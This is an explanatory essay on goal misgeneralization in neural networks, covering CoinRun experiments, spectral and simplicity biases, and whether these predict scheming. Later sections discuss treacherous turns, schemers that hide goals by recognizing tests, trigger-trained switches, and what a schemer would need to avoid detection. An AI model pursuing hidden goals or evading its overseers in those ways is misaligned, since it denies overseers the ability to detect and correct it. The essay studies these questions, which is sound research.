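# Can the simplicity and spectral biases of neural networks predict which goal they learn?

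## Why good performance in training leaves the goal open

Goal misgeneralization happens when a neural network competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, even though its training signal was correct. It can arise when several goals call for the same behaviour in every training situation but different behaviour elsewhere. High reward in training then shows that the network learned one of these goals, but not which one. AI safety researchers disagree about whether anyone can predict that goal from general facts about how neural networks learn, and much of the discussion goes back to a small video game.

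### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well game-playing agents handle levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and moving enemies to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character takes the coin, when it dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

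Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this game by reinforcement learning. A neural network chooses an action from the screen image, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which led to reward become more likely. The coin was worth 10 points. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels with different layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put the coin at a random place within the character's reach. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

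How often an agent ignores the coin is hard to measure, because a character that runs right will hit many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and compared the trained agent with a script that only moved and jumped to the right, with no information about the coin. The trained agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, and the script got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent died less often. In one recording, the agent repeatedly jumps against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

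Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran the same check differently in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They made the coin invisible, and the agent's average reward hardly changed. They used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged over ten training runs, so the effect does not depend on one laboratory's set-up. The result of the original experiment is a little less clear. Its agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent unable to see it would have, so they may have been weakly drawn to it.

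Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels cut the failure sharply, even though an agent that missed it in all of those levels would lose on average at most 0.2 of the 10 points available per level. Moving it in more levels cut the failure further. Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of positions. Agents trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it. In their recordings, published as *coinrun videos*, the agent trained without this variation reaches the end of the level and stays there until time runs out, earning no reward.

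The 2% figure is not a general threshold. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) point out that Langosco and colleagues did not test smaller shares above zero, and they tested a range of shares in three maze games of their own. In two of the games, agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels penalized it. In the third, 1% was enough. The games differ in both difficulty and goals, so the gap has more than one possible cause, but the share of corrective examples clearly does not determine the outcome by itself.

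### Wrong goals, lost skills and wrong rewards

"Run to the right-hand end" is a proxy goal because it coincides with the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. A level with the coin in the middle is a distinguishing situation, one in which the two goals call for different actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define this exactly for game levels, using "policy" to mean a rule that assigns actions to situations. They call a level non-distinguishing when every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. The reverse isn't required, because the definition is meant to identify levels that never penalize pursuit of the proxy.

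An agent can also fail in a new situation because its skills no longer work there. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues compare the CoinRun result with a version of the game with altered image contrast, in which the agent no longer plays competently. Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in a single 3D environment, where an agent must visit coloured spheres in the right order and can learn that order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it smoothly around the obstacles and accumulated negative reward. Only the second failure is goal misgeneralization, and it is the worse of the two, since an agent that moved at random would have scored better.

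Goal misgeneralization also differs from a mistake in the reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment in which human judges rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The policy learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, so the judges rewarded it by mistake. In CoinRun the reward was correct throughout, and the agent would have scored badly if the same reward had been applied to the test levels.

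Lost competence and a wrong goal also need different remedies. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with two learned parts, a model of how the world responds to actions and an estimate of how much reward each outcome brings. Training the world model better repairs lost competence, but if the reward estimate is skewed, it makes the agent more effective at reaching outcomes nobody wanted.

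### What it means to say that an agent has a goal

The researchers in these experiments inferred goals from what the agents did, without reading them out of the network, and the definitions allow for that. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal in a given setting if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well there. The network need not represent the goal internally or have anything like a desire for it. The same behaviour can be consistent with several goals. On this account, goal misgeneralization occurs when behaviour in a new setting is consistent with some other goal but not the intended one, even though the network has the skills that the intended goal requires. They provisionally count a skill as present if a little extra training or prompting would bring it out.

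Langosco and colleagues offer a more mathematical criterion, which asks whether a goal explains the behaviour better than a mere habit does. Take a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what an agent did. Its probability under the hypothesis of goal-directedness is an average over possible reward functions $R$, each with a prior weight $\eta(R)$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

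A matching average over "devices", which are fixed rules that react to observations without aiming at anything, gives $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average in the test environment while reward is low. In a test on constructed paths through a grid, the criterion gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random after a change of starting point. The sums become intractable in environments much larger than a grid, and, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, the definition leaves "low reward" unspecified.

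Any claim that an agent "has goal G" is also relative to the situations in which someone has tested it. In CoinRun, "run right" and "go to the wall at the end" both fit everything the agents did in the ordinary test levels. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and went through it every time, which favours "run right". The network also had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. Its estimate peaked just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. A single training run had therefore produced two conflicting proxies, running right and reaching the wall, and neither was the coin.

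### Why the reward cannot choose

Training-compatible goals are different goals that would all produce near-optimal behaviour on the training data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a strict case, called goal-environment ambiguity, in which two goals have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. One of its examples is a model that learns to label computer code as correct or faulty from an engineer's judgements. If every judgement in the training set is right, "give the true label" and "give the label this engineer would give" earn identical scores. The two goals require different labels for code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to spot.

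A short lemma follows from the definition. Suppose a training method may output any agent that performs optimally on the training distributions, and the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that diverges badly from it elsewhere. Then the method may output an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere, because the learning algorithm receives rewards but not the designer's intention, and the rewards in training are the same whichever goal the agent's behaviour serves. More data of the same kind does not help. Shah and colleagues drew their CoinRun training levels from a pool of almost 100 million, but with the coin always at the end of the level, the agents still learned to run to the end.

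Training can still produce an agent that pursues a proxy even if a few situations distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that a share α of training levels is distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the other levels, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops at a policy that is good enough, say within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at the proxy-seeking agent.

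Both results are about what can happen. The lemma of Friedl and colleagues concerns a training method that does not favor any successful agent over another, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that their theorem does not model inductive bias. Real training methods do favor some successful agents over others. In CoinRun, training repeatedly produced agents that run to the right, whereas choosing at random among the goals compatible with training would have produced some agents that seek the coin.

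### Inductive bias

AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, uses an example to show how data can leave a prediction open. For a few days, a person records how energetic they feel. They plot the records against time, join neighbouring points with straight lines, and extend the outermost lines at either end. The result is passable between the points, but if the last line slopes down, the curve predicts that the person's energy will fall for ever. A wave that repeats every day could pass through the same points and would forecast next week far better. Both curves fit the data, so the choice between them depends on the method of drawing.

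Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning process prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the training examples, as quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025). Mitchell also proved that a learner without any such basis can do no better than memorize. A learner therefore needs some bias to generalize, and the practical question is which solutions the bias favors.

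The straight-line method has a rigid bias, because it cannot draw a wave at all. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) emphasizes softer biases, under which a learner can represent all the candidate solutions but still favors some of them. CoinRun is an example. When the coin was always in the same place during training, the network learned a different goal from the intended one. The same kind of network learned to go for the coin once a small share of levels had it elsewhere, so it was able to represent the intended goal in both cases.

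Research has focused mostly on two soft biases of neural networks. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to compute simple functions, under some stated measure of simplicity. Spectral bias is their tendency to fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones.

Shah and colleagues say that the concept of goal misgeneralization establishes that training can yield either the intended goal or a different one, but does not predict which. They expect inductive biases to make one of the two much more likely in practice, and suggest that understanding those biases better could let researchers foresee the failure or even avoid it. Langosco and colleagues also attribute the outcome mostly to inductive bias. They expect agents to pick up proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, because the proxy depends on simpler features or provides feedback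 more often. In CoinRun, "run right" does look easier to learn than "find the coin". But they offered this explanation after seeing the result, and they list the question of which proxies agents are most likely to learn as future work.

### Three rival predictions

Some people expect the biases of neural networks to favour consistent behaviour. AISafety.info reports that Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope have argued this about the treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well throughout training and turns on its overseers afterwards. Such a turn requires an abrupt change of behaviour between training and deployment. Networks are slow to learn rapidly varying functions, so by default they should fail to learn this change. A commenter on the article was not convinced, because nobody has shown how to tell whether a high-level pattern such as deception counts as rapidly varying in the technical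 sense. The commenter found the opposing claims about short descriptions similarly hand-wavy.

Those opposing claims start from simplicity. If training favours the simplest goal that fits the data, and the intended goal is complex, then the network should learn a cruder goal instead, as the CoinRun agents appear to have done. A more alarming version concerns scheming, which means behaving well in training to pursue a different goal later. Shah and colleagues describe two highly capable systems, one that does its task as its designers intended and one that pursues some other goal but knows that misbehaviour would get it shut down. The two act identically throughout training, so they receive the same reward. On this view, training may favour the schemer because almost any goal, including a very simple one, can motivate good behaviour in training.

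Others doubt that general biases can predict much without the details of the training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents in more than 100 different ways and found that what the agents pursued in new mazes depended on which features of the target object were most salient to the network and which goals it had learned early on. Chance can matter too. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified maze task and found that changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a training run, could change which object an agent preferred, so nobody could have predicted the switch from the architecture, the algorithm or the task.

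## The case that networks favour slowly varying behaviour

The argument that networks will not learn a treacherous turn rests on spectral bias, which two research groups reported independently in 2018. Later work explained it mathematically for very wide networks and measured it in ordinary image classifiers. Applying spectral bias to an AI system's goals is harder, because it requires defining what it means for behaviour to vary slowly.

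### The frequency of a function

A trained network computes a function from inputs to outputs. If the input is a single number, the Fourier transform splits this function into a sum of sine waves. The slow waves give its broad shape and the fast ones add fine detail. A sudden jump needs waves of many frequencies, but in very different amounts. In a square wave, which alternates between a high and a low value at regular intervals, the slowest sine wave accounts for 81% of the variation. A network that had fitted only this wave would put the high and low stretches in the right places but blur the edges between them.

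*Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two meanings of "frequency" for an image classifier, which has one input per pixel. Image frequency is how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next, while response frequency is how quickly the network's output changes as the pixels' intensities change. Spectral bias concerns response frequency. Even when a picture is full of sharp edges, small changes to its pixels may hardly change the classifier's output. Adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to an image causes a large change in the output, are a sign of high response frequencies.

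### Experiments with sine waves

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a network with six layers of 256 units on 200 evenly spaced samples of a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. Every 100 steps, they measured how much of each wave the network's output contained. The network learned the waves in order, from slowest to fastest. The order stayed the same when they repeated the experiment with amplitudes that rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, so that the fast waves accounted for most of the error.

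After training networks on such a target, they also shifted all the weights by small random amounts. The fast waves in the output degraded well before the slow ones. This suggests that a network needs finely tuned weights to express a high-frequency function, and that such functions occupy only a small part of the space of possible weights.

The other group's paper, *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018), reports the slow-to-fast order only for functions in which low frequencies dominate, whereas the order also appeared in the experiment with rising amplitudes, where they did not. Xu and colleagues later saw the same order in a different network, a single layer of 8,000 units trained on sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x). They also showed that not every step-by-step method follows this order. On Poisson's equation, a standard equation in physics, their network found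 the slow parts of the solution first, but the Jacobi method, a conventional numerical solver, found the fast parts first.

### Why the slow parts come first

For very wide networks a short calculation explains the order, and Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, set it out in full. Let $f$ be the list of the network's outputs on the training inputs, $y$ the list of correct outputs, and $e = f - y$ the error. Gradient descent moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. In the limit of small steps,

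$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta J^{\top} e$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $J$ is a table of derivatives that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. A small change in the weights changes the outputs by $J$ times that amount, so the error obeys

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -\eta K e, \qquad K = J J^{\top}$$

The matrix $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for a pair of inputs measures how much a training step that corrects the output on one input also changes the output on the other.

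In general $K$ changes as the weights change, which makes the equation hard to solve. As a suitably scaled network becomes wider, however, $K$ settles towards a matrix that stays constant throughout training. The equation is then linear, and it separates into independent parts along the eigenvectors of $K$, which are the patterns of error that $K$ rescales without mixing. If $\lambda_i$ is the scaling factor of pattern $i$, its eigenvalue, then the error along that pattern shrinks exponentially:

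$$e_i(t) = e_i(0)\, e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$$

Components with larger eigenvalues are learned faster. At $\eta t = 5$, a component with eigenvalue 1 has 0.7% of its error left, and a component with eigenvalue 0.01 has 95%. The slower component needs 100 times as many steps to reach the same 0.7%. Raising the learning rate cannot remove this difference, because training becomes unstable if the steps are too large for the biggest eigenvalue.

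Two training inputs are enough to show what these patterns look like. Suppose the inputs are nearly identical, and that

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.505 & 0.495 \\ 0.495 & 0.505 \end{pmatrix}$$

A step that raises the output on one input raises the output on the other by almost as much. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 is a shared error, in which both outputs are too high or too low by the same amount. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.01 is a contrast, in which one output is too high and the other too low. By $\eta t = 5$ the network has learned the average of the two correct outputs almost perfectly but little of the difference between them. A rapidly varying function takes different values on neighbouring inputs, so it consists largely of contrasts like this one.

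In symmetrical cases, the eigenvectors are exactly the waves of Fourier analysis. Kalvankar's master's thesis, *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), considers inputs spread evenly around a circle. The kernel then depends only on the angle between two inputs, its eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves, and slower waves have larger eigenvalues. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) gives the corresponding result for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. With less regular data, the eigenvectors depend on the architecture and on where the training inputs lie, and they may not look like waves.

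Real networks have finite width, and their kernels change during training. Kalvankar finds that if the kernel stays fixed at its initial value, finite width causes little deviation from the theory for the slowest waves, and the deviation shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width. The theory fails once the kernel changes. In narrow networks on the circle, the kernel's lowest-frequency components grew stronger during training, which increased the preference for slow functions. But this is one simple setting, and Kalvankar names a theory of evolving kernels as the main open problem. This gap matters for any argument about goals because a changing kernel is a sign that the network is learning new features of its inputs.

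### Measurements in image classifiers

Nobody can compute a full Fourier transform over hundreds of pixels, so researchers have measured spectral bias in image networks indirectly. Xu and colleagues blurred the labels of a training set by averaging each one with the labels of nearby images. They treated the blurred labels as the slow part of the target and the remainder as the fast part. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the error on the slow part fell much faster than the error on the fast part. This held for a small convolutional network and for VGG16, a much deeper one.

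Rahaman and colleagues added noise in the form of a wave to the labels of MNIST digits. Slowly varying noise damaged the network's performance on held-out digits because the network fitted it straight away. Rapidly varying noise had little effect on the best held-out performance during training, which the network reached after learning the digits but before learning the noise.

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2022), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, extended this method to more accurate classifiers. They made the CIFAR-10 labels less certain by an amount that rose and fell as a wave across the space of images. The networks learned slow waves almost immediately but did not learn sufficiently fast ones within 250 passes through the data. Wider networks learned a wave of a given frequency more easily, so the bias weakens with width. The networks also learned waves more easily in the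 directions of the broad, smooth variations common in natural photographs, possibly because the training images are densest there.

Their second method, which needs no noise, was to blend one test image gradually into another, usually in 50 to 100 steps, and measure how much of the resulting change in the network's output was high-frequency. On CIFAR-10 they used 200 pairs of images within each class and 200 for each pair of different classes. As training went on, the output became smoother along paths within a class and less smooth along paths between classes. This gap in smoothness was larger in more accurate networks, whether the accuracy came from longer training, more data or a better architecture.

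The gap also widened during training on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, although some architectures also became less smooth along paths within a class. Networks were least smooth within the classes whose pictures varied most. These results suggest that a good classifier is smooth where the training labels agree and changes sharply where they differ. However, the paths pass through blends of two photographs, which are unlike anything in the training data.

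### The bias depends on the optimizer

The exponential formula assumes plain gradient descent. Jiang and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, studied what happens with preconditioned gradient descent, which uses information about the curvature of the error to take longer steps in directions where progress is slow. In one such method, Levenberg–Marquardt, the decay rate of a component changes from $\lambda$ to

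$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \mu}$$

where $\mu$ is a damping setting that the user chooses. With $\mu = 0.01$, the rates for eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01 become 0.99 and 0.5. At $\eta t = 5$ the slow component has 8% of its error left instead of 95%. As $\mu$ approaches zero the method turns into Gauss–Newton, in which all components shrink at the same rate, apart from any whose eigenvalues fall below a numerical cutoff.

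A small network trained on a sum of three sine waves behaved as the formulas predict. With Gauss–Newton, the errors at the first ten frequencies shrank at nearly the same rate. Levenberg–Marquardt fell between Gauss–Newton and ordinary training. The advantage faded once the kernel was no longer nearly constant.

Weakening the bias hurt generalization. On a modular addition task, a small transformer trained with a version of Gauss–Newton reached only 45% accuracy on held-out examples, compared with 100% for Adam, a standard optimizer. On MNIST, Levenberg–Marquardt alone also generalized worse than standard methods, but running it for 2,000 steps and then switching to AdamW, a variant of Adam, for 20,000 steps recovered the lost accuracy.

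Spectral bias is therefore a property of a network together with its training method, and a prediction about goals that relies on it has to specify both. Such a prediction can still apply to networks trained with Adam, which corrects for curvature only partly because it gives each weight its own learning rate but ignores interactions between weights. Rahaman and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both used Adam in their sine-wave experiments and still found a clear bias. The methods that remove the bias take a lot of computation and, on these tasks, generalized worse, so developers have little reason to use them throughout training.

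### The argument against scheming

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay for the AI Optimists blog, that spectral bias should count against scheming. The bias favours functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change, but a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues reveal that it is no longer in a test and could succeed.

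The example with two nearly identical inputs shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose one input is a test and the other is a real opportunity to escape, with only a faint cue to tell them apart. A schemer must behave in opposite ways on the two, and gradient descent learns that difference 100 times more slowly than it learns what the two outputs share. Scheming is even harder to learn than the example suggests, because there the training data contained both inputs and pushed the network to separate them. An AI system's training data contain no reward for escaping, so nothing pushes the network to learn the difference. Measurements of image classifiers are consistent with this, since the networks' outputs changed sharply between classes, where the labels required it, and mostly more smoothly elsewhere.

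A defender of the scheming hypothesis might answer that a schemer's goal stays the same while its circumstances change. Belrose and Pope, however, reject the idea that an AI system has an inner goal separate from its behaviour. They see a goal as a description of a pattern in what the system does, and the system itself as many habits that different contexts activate. If they are right, inductive biases act on the mapping from inputs to behaviour, and a constant inner goal cannot make an abrupt mapping easier to learn.

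Belrose and Pope also argue that modern networks behave roughly like collections of shallower networks, which would find it hard to carry out the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to involve. This point and the one about spectral bias take up only a few lines of their essay, most of which attacks the "counting argument" that schemers are likely because so many different goals would lead to scheming. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less, based on the whole essay rather than on spectral bias alone.

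### Whether a treacherous turn is a high-frequency function

A function's frequency depends on the space of inputs, so the same behaviour can vary quickly in one space and slowly in another. Rahaman and colleagues demonstrated this by bending a line into the outline of a flower and training a network to output a signal that varied along the outline, given only the two coordinates of each point. The signal contained waves that oscillated up to 200 times around the outline. The network learned the fast waves more easily when the flower had more petals, even though the signal along the outline stayed the same.

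The equation of the curve shows why. On a flower with 20 petals, the distance from the centre is

$$r = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sin(2\pi \cdot 20\, z)$$

where $z$ is the position along the outline. A wave that oscillates 20 times along the outline is then equal to $2(r - 1)$. Someone walking along the curve would see it change rapidly, but in the plane it is just a gentle function of the distance from the centre.

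Something similar could happen inside a language model. Two prompts that differ only in a sentence mentioning a test environment are nearly identical as text. But if the network's early layers represent "this is a test" as a prominent feature, the prompts are far apart as inputs to the later layers, which can then switch the system's behaviour using a slowly varying function of that feature. How subtle a cue is therefore depends on what the network has already learned to represent, and a highly capable system might represent its own circumstances well.

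A useful assistant must make sharp changes of this kind. Adding "not" to an instruction barely changes the text but can reverse the correct response, and language models routinely handle this. Researchers have also deliberately trained models to switch behaviour when a trigger appears in the prompt. The bias therefore does not prevent a network from learning a treacherous turn. But training rewarded the switches in these examples, so they do not show whether a network would learn one without that reward.

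Even in the raw input space, a function can switch sharply and still be mostly low-frequency. The square wave does this by holding one value across a wide region and another across the next. Functions are hard to learn when they alternate many times within a small region. Belrose and Pope's argument is therefore strongest if real opportunities to misbehave are scattered among tests that look almost identical to them. It is weaker if real use differs from training in many ways at once, such as longer tasks, later dates and real money, because the system could then treat real use as one large, separate region.

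A bias towards smoothness might also change how a schemer behaves without preventing scheming. Suppose a system's readiness to misbehave rises gradually with its estimate of the probability that nobody is watching. This rule is smooth in the estimate, so spectral bias would not stop a network from learning it. But the system would sometimes misbehave in training when its estimate was intermediate, which would give its overseers a chance to notice and penalize it. To stay hidden, a schemer needs either a sharp threshold for misbehaving or an estimate that is almost never wrong.

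All of this makes "high-frequency" a vague description of deception, as the commenter on the AISafety.info article complained. Belrose and Pope reply, fairly, that the research on spectral bias at least concerns real neural networks. They trace the literature on scheming to speculation about Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that no computer can carry out and works nothing like a neural network. By contrast, researchers have derived spectral bias from the equations of gradient descent, and several groups have measured it in working classifiers.

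That is good evidence for the premise about how networks learn, which is better supported than most premises in this debate. However, the measurements concern pixels and points on curves. None of these studies measured the frequency of a high-level behaviour such as deception, so the evidence for the premise about scheming is thin.

### From the order of learning to the final network

Spectral bias primarily describes how fast a network learns different patterns. In the exponential formula, the error along every pattern with a positive eigenvalue eventually shrinks to zero, however small the eigenvalue. If two goals fit the training data equally well, both are consistent with this result. Spectral bias can therefore predict which goal the network learns only if it also affects the final function.

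If the kernel is constant, it does affect the final function. By a standard result, a network that starts with outputs of zero and trains until it fits the data exactly will arrive at the fitting function with the smallest value of

$$\sum_i \frac{c_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the size of the function's component along the kernel's eigenfunction $i$. A component with eigenvalue 0.01 adds 100 times as much to this sum as an equally large component with eigenvalue 1. Of all the ways to extend the training data to new inputs, the network picks a slowly varying one.

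This preference is distinct from the order of learning. Gauss–Newton removes the slow-to-fast order, but with a constant kernel, both it and Levenberg–Marquardt reach the same final function as gradient descent, provided that they run to zero error and no component falls below the cutoff. This is because all three methods move the weights only along combinations of the same gradients. The poorer generalization that Jiang and colleagues observed must therefore come from something the constant-kernel model leaves out. They suspect that the preconditioned methods stay too close to the constant-kernel regime and so fail to learn useful features. If so, much of what determines how a practical network generalizes is outside the part of the theory that explains spectral bias.

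Xu and colleagues infer a bias in the final function from the order in which a network learns different frequencies, and in one of their examples the network fails to learn the right function. That function, parity, multiplies together a list of inputs that are each 1 or −1, so changing any single input flips the answer. Almost all of its variation is at high frequencies. They trained a network on 200 randomly chosen cases out of the 1,024 possible with ten inputs. A small sample of a fast function can contain slow patterns by chance, just as a fast wheel on film can appear to turn slowly backwards. The network fitted the sample using these accidental patterns, and its outputs on the full set of cases differed from parity at almost every frequency. Spectral bias correctly predicts this kind of mistake, in which the network learns a smooth function instead of the right one.

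In other cases the bias does not determine the outcome. Rahaman and colleagues trained two networks, identical except for their random starting weights, to classify points on the outline of a 20-petal flower. Both classified the outline almost perfectly but disagreed about much of the surrounding plane. Points away from the outline correspond to new situations for an AI system, so the disagreement shows that two training runs with the same spectral bias can generalize differently.

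The order of learning can still matter, because training does not always run to the end. Once a slowly varying solution earns nearly all of the reward, little error remains to drive further change, so a solution that the network would have learned later may never appear. This gives any smooth behaviour that earns the reward an advantage over a treacherous turn.

### Wrong goals can be smooth too

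CoinRun is a good test of whether smoothness favours the intended goal, because the behaviour each goal produces is easy to describe as a function of the coin's position. An agent that runs right behaves the same wherever the coin is, so its behaviour has a frequency of zero with respect to the coin's position. An agent that seeks the coin has to reverse direction when the coin moves from just in front of the character to just behind it. Running right, the proxy, is therefore smoother, and a preference for slowly varying functions would predict the agents that Langosco and colleagues found. The match is only weak evidence for the theory, since nobody measured the frequencies and the explanation came after the result, but it does show that a bias towards smooth behaviour can favour a proxy over the intended goal.

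Belrose and Pope's argument is about systems that switch from good behaviour to bad, but many systems with the wrong goal would never switch. The model that labels code as one particular engineer would, for example, follows the same rule in training and in use. A bias towards smoothness gives no general reason to expect the model to learn the correct rule instead. If correct labels depend on finer details of the code than the engineer's labels do, the bias favours the engineer's rule.

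A bias against sudden switches would still make wrong goals easier to find. An agent that consistently pursues a proxy reveals it the first time anyone tests a situation where the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour. The CoinRun agents did this when researchers moved the coin, whereas a schemer that recognized the test would hide its goal by going for the coin.

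## The case that networks favour simple proxy goals

Simplicity bias, unlike spectral bias, concerns how much information it takes to specify the whole function a network computes. The main argument for it starts from counts of how many weight settings produce each function, before any training. Some AI safety researchers infer from such counts that a network will usually adopt the simplest goal that earns reward in training, and that this goal will often be a proxy.

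### Drawing weights at random

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function. For example, if the output unit is biased strongly enough towards 0, the network outputs 0 on every input whatever most of its other weights are, so a large region of weight space corresponds to this one function. An irregular function requires particular combinations of values for many weights, so its region is small.

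To measure these regions, the researchers used a small network with seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 units, and one binary output. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a list of 128 zeros and ones. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them. The researchers drew its weights at random up to 10 billion times, without any training, and counted how often each function came up.

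If all the functions were equally likely, 10 billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. Their frequencies closely followed a formula with no adjustable parameters, in which the function of rank $r$ has probability

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}}$$

This gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and the rarest one about 39 orders of magnitude lower. The 10 billion draws cover only about the first ten of those orders of magnitude, and the rest are extrapolated.

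The common functions were simple by a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, a family of methods for shrinking files. The method reads a function's list of outputs from one end and cuts it into "words", ending each word once it forms a stretch that has not occurred earlier. A repeating list therefore has fewer words than a random-looking one. Valle Pérez and colleagues average the number of words over a forward and a backward reading, then multiply by 7, the base-2 logarithm of the list's length. They use the result in place of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the list, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

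The relation between probability and complexity fits a general result about maps from inputs to outputs:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here $K(f)$ is the estimated complexity of the function $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the network but not on $f$. The inequality gives only an upper bound on probability, so complex functions must be rare, but simple ones can be rare too. Any bias in a map must take this form, but the inequality does not prove that a given map is biased, so the experiment was necessary. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar pattern in a four-layer convolutional network that sorted 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs into two groups. Labellings that were more probable under random weights were simpler, as measured by how many images lie close to a boundary between labels.

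### From random weights to trained networks

Nobody trains a network by drawing weights until some setting happens to work, so these counts matter only if training finds functions in similar proportions. If it does, Bayes' rule gives the probability of ending up with the function $f$ after training on a set of examples $S$. For any function that fits every example,

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

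and for all others the probability is zero. $P(S)$ is the total probability of all the functions that fit, and it is the same whichever $f$ is in question. Two functions that both fit the data therefore keep the ratio they had before training. This is the situation of two training-compatible goals. If random weights produce the behaviour of one goal 1,000 times as often as that of the other, then training will too.

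Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the assumption by training their small network on many random selections of 118 of the 128 inputs, using Adam and another variant of gradient descent. How often training produced each function agreed closely with the Bayesian estimate, with some scatter. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, an overlapping group (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) then weakened the simplicity bias to test whether it was responsible for good generalization.

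Their network had ten layers of 40 units, each with an S-shaped activation function called tanh, which turns the unit's summed input into its output. Drawing the initial weights of such a network from a wider distribution weakens its simplicity bias. The researchers compared standard deviations of 1 and 8, and used 100 million random draws to estimate which functions each version favours. They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starting points, until they fitted those 64 perfectly. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

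The strongly biased network generalized much better than the weakly biased one when the target function was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex. In the three cases examined closely, the function that the strongly biased network learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the weakly biased network tended to learn something more complex. The strongly biased network's behaviour is the closest these experiments come to a proxy goal, because the examples specified only half of the function and the network completed it with a simpler rule than the intended one.

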